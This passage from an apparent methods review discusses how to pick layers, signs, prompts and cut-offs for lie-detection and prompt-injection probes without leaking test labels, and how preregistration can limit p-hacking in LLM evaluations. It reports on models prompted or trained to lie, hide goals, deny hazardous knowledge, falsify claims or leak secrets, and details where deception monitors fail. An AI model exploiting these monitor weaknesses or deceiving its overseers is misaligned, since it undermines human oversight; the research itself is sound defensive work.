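In the on-policy test, each answer stays with the system prompt that produced it. A probe can then do well by recognising the persona's prompt, without registering whether the answer is true. A second test therefore puts both answers after the persona's prompt. Three more tests separate truth from something that often accompanies it:

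- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes the false answer but doesn't have to give it.
- **Compliance:** the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. If the prompt asks for square brackets, the choices for 7 + 6 might be "(13)" and "[11]".

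For each probe, von Klinski's team chose the earliest layer with the best AUROC on validation data held out from that probe's own training set. This usually gave a layer near the middle of the model, but for two of the probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues it gave layers 4 and 5. The team gave these two an advantage by choosing the layer that did best on a separate role-play dataset, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done, which led to layers 22 and 36. They published the results for both choices on Llama. In these results, an AUROC above 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank true answers as more honest.

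| Probe | Layer | On-policy | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

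For the first probe, using layer 22 instead of layer 4 raised the on-policy score by 0.217 but lowered three of the other four scores, including compliance, which fell from about chance to 0.170. The gain came on the test that most resembles the role-play data used to choose the layer. Reporting only layer 4 would have suggested that the probe detects very little. At layer 22 it clearly detects something, but the signal accompanies truth in one test and falsehood in another.

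The role-play dataset was separate from the five tests, so none of this is tuning on the test data. The results still benefited from labels, because someone without labelled role-play lies would have been left with layer 4.

### Reversing the sign

The second probe is computed from the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reversed its intuitive direction because their results looked better that way. The probe scored 0.196 on the new on-policy test.

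Reversing the sign turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so the probe's five scores at layer 36 would become 0.804, 0.345, 0.357, 1.000 and 0.044, and neither sign gives good scores on all five. The reversed probe also closely resembles the other probes, most of which did well on-policy and all of which did badly on compliance (0.03 to 0.39). The 0.956 on compliance in the table therefore probably reflects the same dependence on compliance with the opposite sign, and isn't evidence of a sturdier probe.

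A detector's sign is a single yes-or-no choice, but it can move a score from 0.2 to 0.8. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) fixed the sign of their new detector before any evaluation and, like Yen, compared its scores with those of random directions.

### Layers fixed before the final test

Several studies from October 2026 choose the layer without using the test data. The strictest split is in *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which steers models towards or away from harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. It uses 35 scenarios to compute the steering direction, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. It keeps related requests and all their translations in the same group.

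Even such a careful split can't guarantee a good choice of layer. For one Qwen model, the 2,560 responses used to choose the layer included only two harmful ones, both from the same family of scenarios, so the choice of layer 18 was close to arbitrary.

Training data can also be too easy to show which layer is best. Bajwa and Poesio rebuilt the honest-or-dishonest probe for a smaller Llama model and chose the layer by cross-validation on the training facts. Layers 11 to 20 all scored at least 0.996, and two tied at 1.000, so they used the earlier one, layer 12. At that layer, their best probe scored 0.992 on lies built like the training data, but only 0.706 on role-play with a different structure.

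When many layers tie, the tie-breaking rule determines which one is used. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, had the same problem and chose the layer nearest the middle among those within 0.005 of the best. A similar rule might have let von Klinski and colleagues avoid switching from layers 4 and 5.

### Confounded training data

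Jeon and colleagues found that choosing a layer on test data inflated scores by 0.034 on average, which can't explain a compliance score of 0.03. Most of the probes were trained on data in which the true answers were also the obedient or more probable ones. A probe that detects obedience does perfectly on such data and on fresh data of the same kind. Testing on fresh data therefore reveals scores inflated by selection, but revealing a confounded probe takes examples in which the true answer is not the obedient one.

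Von Klinski and colleagues show the difference by improving one probe step by step. The probe was trained on plain true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. Reading the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised its on-policy score from 0.628 to 0.900, but its compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. With the statements in chat format, the on-policy score stayed high and the compliance score stayed low.

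They then added training questions that instructed the model to give the wrong answer, such as always answering "No" when the correct answer is "Yes". The probe saw both answers, labelled by whether they were true. Compliance rose to 1.000, and the score with both answers after the persona's prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.976. A better token position had already restored much of the probe's ordinary performance, but the probe depended on obedience until the training data changed.

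The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, as they admit, because they designed the new training questions to break that link. The better persona result is stronger evidence, but other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, a probe that asks the model "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

A small game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why validation can't detect this. A model knows a secret bit and should tell it to an ally but tell a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either one, and no amount of held-out ally data can show which. Two probes trained with different system prompts both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, one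 scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Training probes on both kinds of trial raised the AUROC at the final layer from 0.006 to 1.000 in a Gemma model that had learned to deceive the rival every time. The mixed probes also had about twice as many examples, which could explain part of the gain. The prompt states the bit, which makes the truth easier to recover than in most real lies.

Kale and Vishwanath found the same kind of failure in probes that look for prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads. Although they chose the layer on held-out training data and set the cut-offs without test labels, the usual probe reached a median AUROC of 0.99 in the standard test partly by detecting position in the conversation. A classifier given only positions and text lengths scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

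The usual probe's median AUROC dropped to 0.87 when each attack was compared with the same moment in a conversation without the injection. At its default cut-off, the probe flagged 80% of these harmless versions. A new probe, trained with such harmless versions and look-alikes added to the data, reached an AUROC of 0.98 and cut false alarms to 17%. In unfamiliar applications, it still raised few false alarms but caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the usual probe.

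### Larger models and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. Two were probes, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the "Did you lie?" probe. The third used the model's answers to unrelated questions, and the fourth was a second language model that judged the written reasoning. The researchers chose layers and other settings using 3,000 examples whose prompts and questions did not appear in the test.

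When a prompt led models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlations between detector performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

The results were much worse for 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The table uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5.

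| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge reached 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the hidden belief showed in the written reasoning.

The first probe's collapse comes partly from its cut-off, which was set on ordinary replies and was in the wrong place. Its AUROC fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest replies. If the scores for lies and honest replies are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best cut-off.

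Better training data may recover much of the rest. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes that read six layers at once, which removes the need to choose a single layer. They report AUROCs of up to 0.997 on models with a hidden goal, where Cooney and colleagues had found probes weak. Both the data and the type of probe changed, so either could explain the result.

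Their probes score a model's reply to a follow-up question, which left them some freedom in how to word it. They tried three wordings, then used one for one coding benchmark and a more specific one for another, where the long episodes otherwise caused false alarms. That choice seems to draw on results from the benchmark itself. The probes beat the best text-based monitors by 0.010 and 0.004, margins small enough that the wording could matter, whereas the hidden-goal result is far too large to depend on it.

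### From a good ranking to a useful alarm

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when it must rarely raise false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified claims by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when the cut-off flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

Changing the layer a probe reads can improve how well it ranks lies without making it flag them at the usual cut-off. Al Zami and colleagues describe a test in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it does know. A standard probe at layer 20 of Llama had an AUROC of 0.12. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the usual 1% cut-off.

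*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) locked the cut-offs before testing monitors that predict whether an agent will obey an injected instruction. One monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 dangerous cases at a cut-off meant to allow 5% false alarms. Two others had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at cut-offs meant to allow 10%. Locking a cut-off prevents tuning it on the test data, but it can still fail if the calibration data differ from the test data.

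Gao also calculates the minimum number of harmless cases needed to set a cut-off. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate stays below α requires at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) independent cases, which is 59 for a rate of 5% and 299 for 1%.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If each call to a model has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests a probe that predicts when an agent is about to leak a secret to a persistent colleague. Raghav chose the layer using the training data and set the cut-off on development episodes to flag 5% of harmless calls. On Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 82% of leaking calls in the test episodes, but stopping the agent at every alarm would have halted most of the harmless episodes.

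## Ways to choose settings without the evaluation labels

A researcher who doesn't use the test labels still has to choose a prompt, a layer and a cut-off. The table lists seven ways to choose them. What the paper may call the result depends on which labels each way uses.

| Procedure | Labels it uses | What the paper may claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate validation split | Same task, outside the test set | A validation-tuned score |
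| Nested cross-validation | Same task, with items taking turns as test items | A validation-tuned score for the whole search |
| Leave-one-out | Only the few examples given to the method | A true few-shot score |
| Settings carried over | Other datasets | A zero-shot score, if the paper names those datasets |
| Published defaults | None of the researcher's own | The score a user gets by following the instructions |
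| Label-free criterion | None | A zero-shot score |
| Mean and spread | None for choosing | The typical score over a stated list of configurations |

### A validation split and one look at the test set

The researcher divides the labelled items into a validation set and a test set, compares all configurations on the validation set, and scores only the best one on the test set. If a benchmark's test labels are secret, the researcher can still split the items whose labels are public. For the GLUE tasks, Fregonara and colleagues pooled the public training and validation items and drew new sets from them.

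*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a paper on a data-analysis agent, applies this strictly. The researchers ran each system once on 80 test tasks and then considered the test set used up. They had used 80 other tasks repeatedly to choose a threshold and compare designs, so they print those scores only beside the test scores. As a result, any comparison that 80 test tasks were too few to settle stayed unsettled.

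Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft gave an early example for prompts in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). They developed Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 on medical exams, and set aside a random 20% of each of nine question sets until the prompt was final. Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions used during development and 91.3% on those set aside, and it scored higher on the latter in six of the nine sets.

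This is good evidence against heavy overfitting, but the hidden sets were small. One had 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. Even the average over nine sets could miss inflation of about a point. Medprompt also isn't zero-shot, since it shows GPT-4 the five most similar training questions with worked answers.

Scores often drop on data that wasn't used to choose the settings. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose a probe's layer for each of 12 models and then rescored the probe on a separate split. The score was lower for nine of the models. The average absolute difference was 4.3% and the largest was 14.1%, but the ranking of model families did not change.

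A small validation set is an unreliable way to find the best configuration, but even a few labels are worth having. Suppose 32 configurations have true accuracies around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Always choosing the best one would gain 6.2 points over the average configuration. By the formulas for the luckiest of several configurations, choosing on 20 labelled items gains 3.4 points, on 50 items 4.5, and on 200 items 5.6. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that 100 labelled examples were usually enough to choose settings within 1% of the oracle's accuracy.

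### Rotating the labelled items

Setting aside a test set uses up scarce data when a researcher has only 200 labelled items. In nested cross-validation, the researcher divides them into, say, five parts and holds one out. The researcher chooses the settings by ordinary cross-validation on the other four, scores the best configuration once on the held-out part, and repeats this for each part. Every item is used for testing, but never to test a configuration it helped to choose. Different rounds may select different layers, so the average score measures the search procedure rather than any single detector.

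According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the search requires K × L × n model fits for K outer parts, L inner parts and n configurations. With five outer parts, five inner parts and 160 configurations, that is 4,000 fits. A method that fits nothing avoids most of this computation, because the researcher can score every configuration directly on the four outer parts that are not held out.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used nested cross-validation to check probes that detect whether a model's answer is correct. The AUROC was 0.905 for Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.910 under ordinary cross-validation, and 0.788 for GPT-2-Large, compared with 0.761. The paper concludes that choosing the settings did not inflate its results, but the comparison is too weak to show that. The ordinary version used one fixed setting, not the best-scoring one, and the search listed for the nested version doesn't include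 the layer. The scores also had margins of 0.04 to 0.05, so a small inflation would not have been detectable.

Rotation fails when related items end up in different parts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that biomedical data can have several levels, such as recordings within sessions and sessions within patients, and that no single grouping captures them all. It also warns that no later split can undo an overlap between test items and a model's pretraining data.

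Scores from different rounds of cross-validation aren't independent. Rubin and colleagues chose a probe's layer on two batches of data and scored it on a third, rotating the batches so that each was used once for scoring. They caution against treating the spread of the three scores as if it came from three separate experiments.

Leave-one-out applies the same idea to the few examples that a few-shot user already has, by predicting each one from the others. It worked well for the blending ratio but poorly for choosing prompts with five examples. The winning leave-one-out score is inflated, so the final score must still come from the test set.

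### Settings carried over from other datasets

A researcher can also tune a method on labeled datasets, freeze the settings, and apply them to new datasets. Goswami and colleagues tuned each of four training-free image classifiers (Tip-Adapter, GDA, and two methods that build on Tip-Adapter) on ImageNet, then tested it with its settings frozen on 14 other datasets. Their own method, CMP, followed a fixed rule instead.

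The table shows accuracy averaged over those 14 datasets for each number of labelled pictures per class. The first figure in each cell comes from tuning on each dataset's own validation set. The second comes from the ImageNet settings or, for CMP, from the rule.

| Method | 1 picture | 4 pictures | 16 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tip-Adapter | 59.3% / 53.9% | 64.3% / 57.1% | 68.4% / 66.9% |
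| APE | 61.5% / 57.3% | 67.8% / 61.3% | 72.6% / 69.8% |
| GDA | 60.1% / 58.3% | 72.4% / 71.3% | 80.7% / 80.3% |
| ProKeR | 60.2% / 59.7% | 70.5% / 66.9% | 79.7% / 79.1% |
| CMP | 63.8% / 61.7% | 74.1% / 73.2% | 81.5% / 80.4% |

With four pictures, Tip-Adapter lost 7.2 points and GDA lost only 1.1. With one picture, APE ranked second when tuned on each dataset but fourth with the ImageNet settings.

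Settings tuned on ImageNet could easily give labelled images too little weight on other datasets, because labelled images add little accuracy on ImageNet. Four labelled images per class raised Tip-Adapter's accuracy from 68.8% to 69.6% on ImageNet, but from 47.7% to 73.4% on a set of satellite images.

CMP's rule sets one weight by the number of pictures, from 0.1 for one picture to 0.5 for 16, and computes the other from how well the pictures and phrases align, so a user needs no validation data. But Goswami and colleagues measured how accuracy varied with these weights on validation sets, and found that the best value of the first weight rises with the number of pictures. They don't report whether they had fixed the rule before seeing this result.

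Tuning on several datasets should be safer than tuning on one. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) describe a method for predicting outcomes from tables such as medical records when the training data leave out part of the population. A language model estimates whether each column raises or lowers the outcome, and a statistical model uses these estimates as starting assumptions. They chose the language model and the number of question templates on four datasets, then tested the method on 11 others.

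The method recovered an average of 45% of the performance lost to the unrepresentative data on the four development datasets, and 41% on the other 11, so the settings seem to have carried over well. The settings did matter, since using 15 templates instead of 10 lowered the AUROC on one dataset from 0.69 to 0.39. However, these averages count every negative result as zero. On a bank-marketing dataset, the method made the predictions worse by 131% of the original loss. Counting negative results in full lowers the average for the 11 datasets to about 29%.

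Medprompt also improved on zero-shot prompting outside medicine, by an average of 7.3 points on eight exams in fields such as law and accounting, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets.

The accuracy lost by carrying over a setting also depends on the method. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* chose settings by accuracy on the data the model was originally trained on. With these settings, a method called EATA scored 0.21 points below the oracle on one variant of ImageNet and 7.11 points below it on another. AdaContrast almost matched the oracle on every dataset.

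### Published defaults

A researcher can carry over settings that someone else chose by copying the published defaults, unchanged, from the method's paper or code. This removes most of the researcher's freedom, unless the paper and the code disagree. But the method's developers may have tuned the defaults on the benchmark used for the evaluation, and the defaults may work poorly on a new task.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues ran two rival methods at their developers' suggested settings where possible. On a concrete-strength dataset, one of them had four times the squared error of ordinary regression. The result doesn't show whether the method itself or those settings caused the high error.

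### Criteria that need no labels

Some researchers try to predict which prompt will work from the model's own probabilities. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of t tokens x₁ to xₜ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ)).

To classify a review, one method attaches each candidate template to it, fills in each possible answer (such as "very pleased" and "not pleased"), and averages each template's perplexity across the answers. It then classifies the review with the template that has the lowest average, because a model should work best with wording like the text it was trained on.

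On four Chinese sentiment datasets with seven templates, this rule picked the second-best template about 60% of the time and the best about 10%. It almost never picked the two useless ones. Over eight datasets, it beat a random choice of template by an average of 9.3 points with RoBERTa and 4.3 with BERT. When the templates were machine-written and often nearly identical, the gains fell to 6.6 and 1.3 points. Perplexity favours long texts, so the templates had to be of similar length.

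A later and broader test was less favourable. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, compared several criteria on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. Prompts chosen by a closely related perplexity rule did no better than the average prompt. They suspect this was because the input could appear anywhere in their prompts, whereas it always came first in earlier ones.

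The evidence from 2024 is also mixed. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) reports that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on most tasks, but not on sorting news by topic. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found that perplexity did not reliably predict which paraphrase of a request would work.

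Other criteria look at the model's answers. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) selects the prompt with the highest mutual information,

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction for each item),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible answers. The first term is high when the model uses all the answers about equally often, and the second is low when it is confident about each item. This came close to the oracle prompt with the largest GPT-3. But a model that was confidently wrong about every item could also get a perfect score, as long as it used all the answers equally.

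In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the best existing criterion simply favoured prompts that produced evenly spread answers. It reached 88% of the oracle prompt's score but did poorly on datasets where some answers are more common than others. A new variant of mutual information reached 95%. Yang and colleagues found this variant by using the labels to compare several variants on the same 13 datasets, so the 95% may be slightly too high.

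Researchers who tune other settings sometimes combine criteria. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) ranks each configuration on seven label-free measures and keeps the configuration with the best average rank. As *AgentSSL* (2026) notes, such measures rest on assumptions that may not hold for every dataset or model, and a user without labels cannot check whether they hold.

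### Reporting many configurations instead of one

A researcher can also run every configuration that seems reasonable, as in a multiverse analysis, instead of choosing one. The researcher then reports the average, standard deviation and extremes of the results.

Cao and colleagues averaged results over 11 phrasings of each request in a small benchmark, comparing each model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2%, with 9.4% for the worst phrasings and 54.9% for the best. They picked the worst and best phrasings separately for each request, so a user would get 9.4% only by using the worst phrasing every time. Averaging also changed a ranking, because Llama-2-70B-chat beat Gemma-1.1-7B with the original wording, 32.2% to 29.6%, but Gemma had the higher average, 31.0% to 29.2%.

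An average over settings depends on which settings it includes. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), more than ten models scored below random guessing when the answer options were labeled with Roman numerals. An average that includes this format mixes knowledge of the subject with the ability to handle the format. For the hypothetical lie detector, an average over all 32 layers would include early layers that nobody would use.

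An average can also hide what a skilled user could obtain, so it is a poor measure in tests for dangerous abilities.

### A complete protocol for the invented detector

Suppose the detector's author has 700 labelled statements, half of them false, and the same 5 prompts, 32 layers and 10 cut-offs as before. The author could proceed as follows.

1. Group each statement with its negation, its paraphrases and any others about the same fact. Assign whole groups at random, with 500 statements for selection and 200 for the test, and lock the test labels away.
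2. Write down the 1,600 configurations, the sign of the score and a rule for ties. Also write down one configuration that needs no labels: layer 17, the plainest prompt and a cut-off at zero.
3. Compute the AUROC of all 160 combinations of prompt and layer on the 500 selection statements, and keep the best.
4. With that prompt and layer fixed, choose the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy on the same 500.
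5. Tune the baseline, which asks the model directly, just as thoroughly on the same 500.
6. Score four configurations once on the 200 test statements: the detector and the baseline, each with and without tuning.

When Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for their lie detector, they also kept paired statements together and compared layers by AUROC, the measure they reported in the final evaluation.

The same 500 statements can be used for steps 3 and 4 because the author doesn't report the scores on them as results. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, the author would need to set the cut-off using several hundred more true statements that weren't used to choose the prompt and layer.

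With the invented figures from the earlier example, the results would be as follows.

| Method | Settings fixed without these labels | Settings tuned on the 500 statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | 68% | 74% |
| Asking the model directly | 71% | 73% |

The paper may report a zero-shot accuracy of 68% and a validation-tuned accuracy of 74%, each with a margin of about 6 points. To make a zero-shot claim with tuned settings, the author would have to tune those settings using statements about other subjects and name those subjects.

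The paper also should not claim that the detector beats asking the model. The detector scored 3 points lower than asking when its settings were chosen without labels, and one point higher, or two statements, when they were chosen with labels. If the two methods disagreed on 40 of the 200 statements, the standard error of that one-point lead would be about 3 points. The paper should also report the score of a probe trained on the same 500 statements.

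If the author finds a bug after step 6, the paper should give the scores from before and after the repair.

### What to disclose

A paper that calls a result zero-shot or training-free should state:

- how many configurations the researchers tried, including any they dropped by hand or in pilot runs
- which data they used to choose each setting, how many items that was, and whether they used the labels
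- how many times they scored the test set, and what they changed in between
- how many configurations they tried for each baseline, and on which data
- how many test items there were, how many independent groups (such as people or facts) these came from, and the margin of error
- the score with default or rule-based settings, next to the tuned score
- which datasets, metrics and items they left out

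## Preregistration of model evaluations

Readers usually cannot check whether a paper lists every configuration the researcher tried. Preregistration gives them a document to compare the paper with. Before collecting data, the researcher writes down the hypotheses, outcome measure, exclusion rules and analysis, and deposits this plan with a service such as OSF or AsPredicted, which records the date. Once the plan is public, readers can see which analyses the researcher added later.

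Preregistration constrains psychologists because they can't check which outcome measure works best on participants they haven't recruited yet. But anyone can run an available language model privately before registering a plan. Someone developing the hypothetical lie detector could run all 1,600 configurations on a public test set, register the best one, run it again and report a preregistered success. Selection would inflate the score as much as before, but readers would trust it more.

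### Two forms for predictive models

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapt preregistration for researchers who train a model and test it on held-out data. They worry about researchers reusing the test set and about researchers redefining the problem until it looks easy. In one earlier study of social media, a model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, because few posts do. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Even without touching the test set, a researcher who tried both versions might publish the first and drop the second.

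Their protocol has two forms. The researcher fills in the first before training, stating the question, the outcome, the input variables, how the training and test data will be built, the metrics and the baselines. They fill in the second after training and validation but before opening the test set, recording the final method, its settings and random seeds, any changes to the first form, and whether they have already had access to the test data. Between the two forms, the researcher can try as many types of model as they like without biasing the test score, as long as the test set stays closed. Someone with a training-free method could fill in the first form before comparing prompts and layers, and the second before the single run on the test set.

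Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the forms in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. They first received training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could explore the variables without seeing which ones predicted depression. Several needed reminders to commit to their choices before training. Without the forms, some would probably have tried both classification and regression and chosen between them based on the training results. One student registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the mean and kept to it despite later preferring the most common value.

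The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three of the six described adjusting the model and going back to the test data, although they had just heard the protocol's purpose explained. Five of the six saw benefits in the protocol. With six students from one university and no comparison group, the trial can't show whether registration makes reported scores more accurate. It does suggest that some people reuse test data because they don't see the harm, and that a registration form alone may not change that. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023), Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the study, warned against treating registration as a stamp of good science, because "it's still an honor system".

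### A template for experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro addresses experiments whose subjects are AI agents, such as the anchoring study with 2,430 versions. These have no held-out test set because the experiment is itself the evaluation, so Vaccaro's template covers the whole configuration.

| Part of the plan | What the researcher states |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The dated version and date of access or, for an open model, the exact weights file and any compression |
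| Settings | Randomness, seeds, token limits, time limits and number of retries |
| Prompts | The full text, including system prompts and worked examples |
| Scoring | The main outcome, statistical test and decision rule, and the version and prompt of any model that grades answers |
| Exclusions | What happens to refused, malformed or filtered replies |
| Robustness checks | Every prompt, model or setting to be compared, all of which the paper must report |
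| Pilot runs | How many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses |

The template also allows staged designs. For example, a researcher might preregister a switch to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

A record of pilot runs is the most direct way to address the problem of private trials. A researcher who tried fifteen wordings before registering one has not necessarily done anything wrong, but may have picked that wording because it gave the expected result. Readers who know about the other fourteen can discount the finding accordingly.

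They still have to take the researcher's word for the number, though. Vaccaro replies that making a false statement in a dated public record is riskier than saying nothing, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs. That risk should deter deliberate deception, but it will have less effect on researchers who forget early runs or never thought of them as pilots.

### Running the plan on the next model

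Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering an experiment before the model it will run on is released, so that researchers cannot privately try it on that model first. The protocol aims to reduce p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The researcher develops the experiment on existing models, with as many attempts as they like, then registers the complete configuration and a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the experiment on the first eligible model released after registration.

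The rule for choosing a model must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise, the researcher could reject an inconvenient model and wait for another. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also state how many unusable replies would disqualify a model and what to do if a new model family appears.

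Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which any effect would be false. In the first, an imaginary researcher wants to show that AI writes many peer reviews. The models classified 100 reviews of machine-learning papers from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI-written reviews should be zero. In the second, the researcher wants to show that a diet programme works. The models read 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on two consecutive days, and judged which day had fewer calories. There was no programme, and the second day had fewer calories in 49 pairs. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day for at least 53% of pairs.

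The 11 configurations included a plain prompt, a prompt with labelled examples, batches of ten items, and different amounts of randomness. Some prompts nudged the model towards the wanted answer, including one that described the second day as a follow-up on which healthier substitutions might mean fewer calories. The 20 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen came out before Thomas and colleagues registered their own plan on 25 March 2026, and six afterwards.

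Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c gives a false effect on model m, and 0 if it doesn't. Let m′ be the next model released that gives usable answers with that configuration. The mitigation rate is

(number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and H(m′, c) = 0) / (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 for which m′ exists).

The false effect did not carry over in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%, 95% interval 54% to 88%) and in 32 of 44 cases for the diaries (73%, 95% interval 58% to 84%).

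The first eligible model in the preregistered run was Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration. Across the two tasks, seven configurations had given a false effect on GPT 5.4, the latest model before that date, and six of them did not give one on Grok 4.20. The registration had not listed GPT 5.4 among the pilot models, but using GPT 5.3 instead leads to the same conclusion, since none of the five configurations that had given a false effect on GPT 5.3 did so on Grok 4.20.

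### How much protection the wait gives

The mitigation rate doesn't show how often a researcher would find a false effect without the protocol, but readers can work this out from the published results for each model and configuration.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with a false effect under at least one configuration | 12 of 19 (63%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Usable results that showed a false effect | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
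| False effects that carried over to the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

The protocol removes most of the advantage of searching. A researcher who could try all 11 configurations on one model and report the best would usually succeed (first row), but one who had to register a successful configuration and rerun it on the next model would succeed about a quarter of the time.

For the diaries, a configuration that had worked on the previous model was hardly more likely to give a false effect (27%) than one picked at random (24%), which suggests that most of these false effects were noise. For the reviews, such a configuration was about twice as likely as a random one to give a false effect, so some configurations do seem to produce false effects across successive models. With only 23 cases, that difference is uncertain.

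The 3-point bar for the diaries is well within sampling noise. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided significance test at the 5% level would require 59%, but they chose the lower bar so that small shifts would count. Only two of the 44 false effects reached 59%, and neither reached it again on the next model. The figures therefore mainly show how often a small fluctuation recurs, and the 27% is not the rate at which a registered study would produce a significant false result. Larger tests would be needed to measure how well registration protects against false effects that readers would take seriously.

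Thomas and colleagues also considered researchers who try to beat the protocol by registering either the configuration that gave the strongest false effect on the latest model or the one that had worked on the most models so far. The mitigation rate was at least 60% under both strategies. It was at least 50% when they considered each provider's models separately, though some providers had few cases.

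A researcher could get around preregistration more effectively by registering many configurations privately and revealing only the one that gives the desired result. Four of the six later models still gave a false effect under at least one configuration. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF makes plans public after a delay, which limits this strategy, but it is still possible.

Thomas and colleagues checked whether the safeguard also hides real effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on a fresh sample. They could not run this check on the reviews because every true label was the same. The check also does not cover effects that only some models can detect.

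The wait for an eligible model is short if the researcher accepts models from all four providers. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5. Restricting the plan to one provider can make the wait much longer. Google's four eligible models, for example, came out 29, 64 and 89 days apart.

Both tasks are binary questions about texts, and the model is only an instrument for answering them, so a finding that depends on which model is used is suspect. The protocol is less suited to studies of the models themselves. If one model shows anchoring and its successor doesn't, the first result may have been a fluke or the two models may really differ, and the rerun can't show which.

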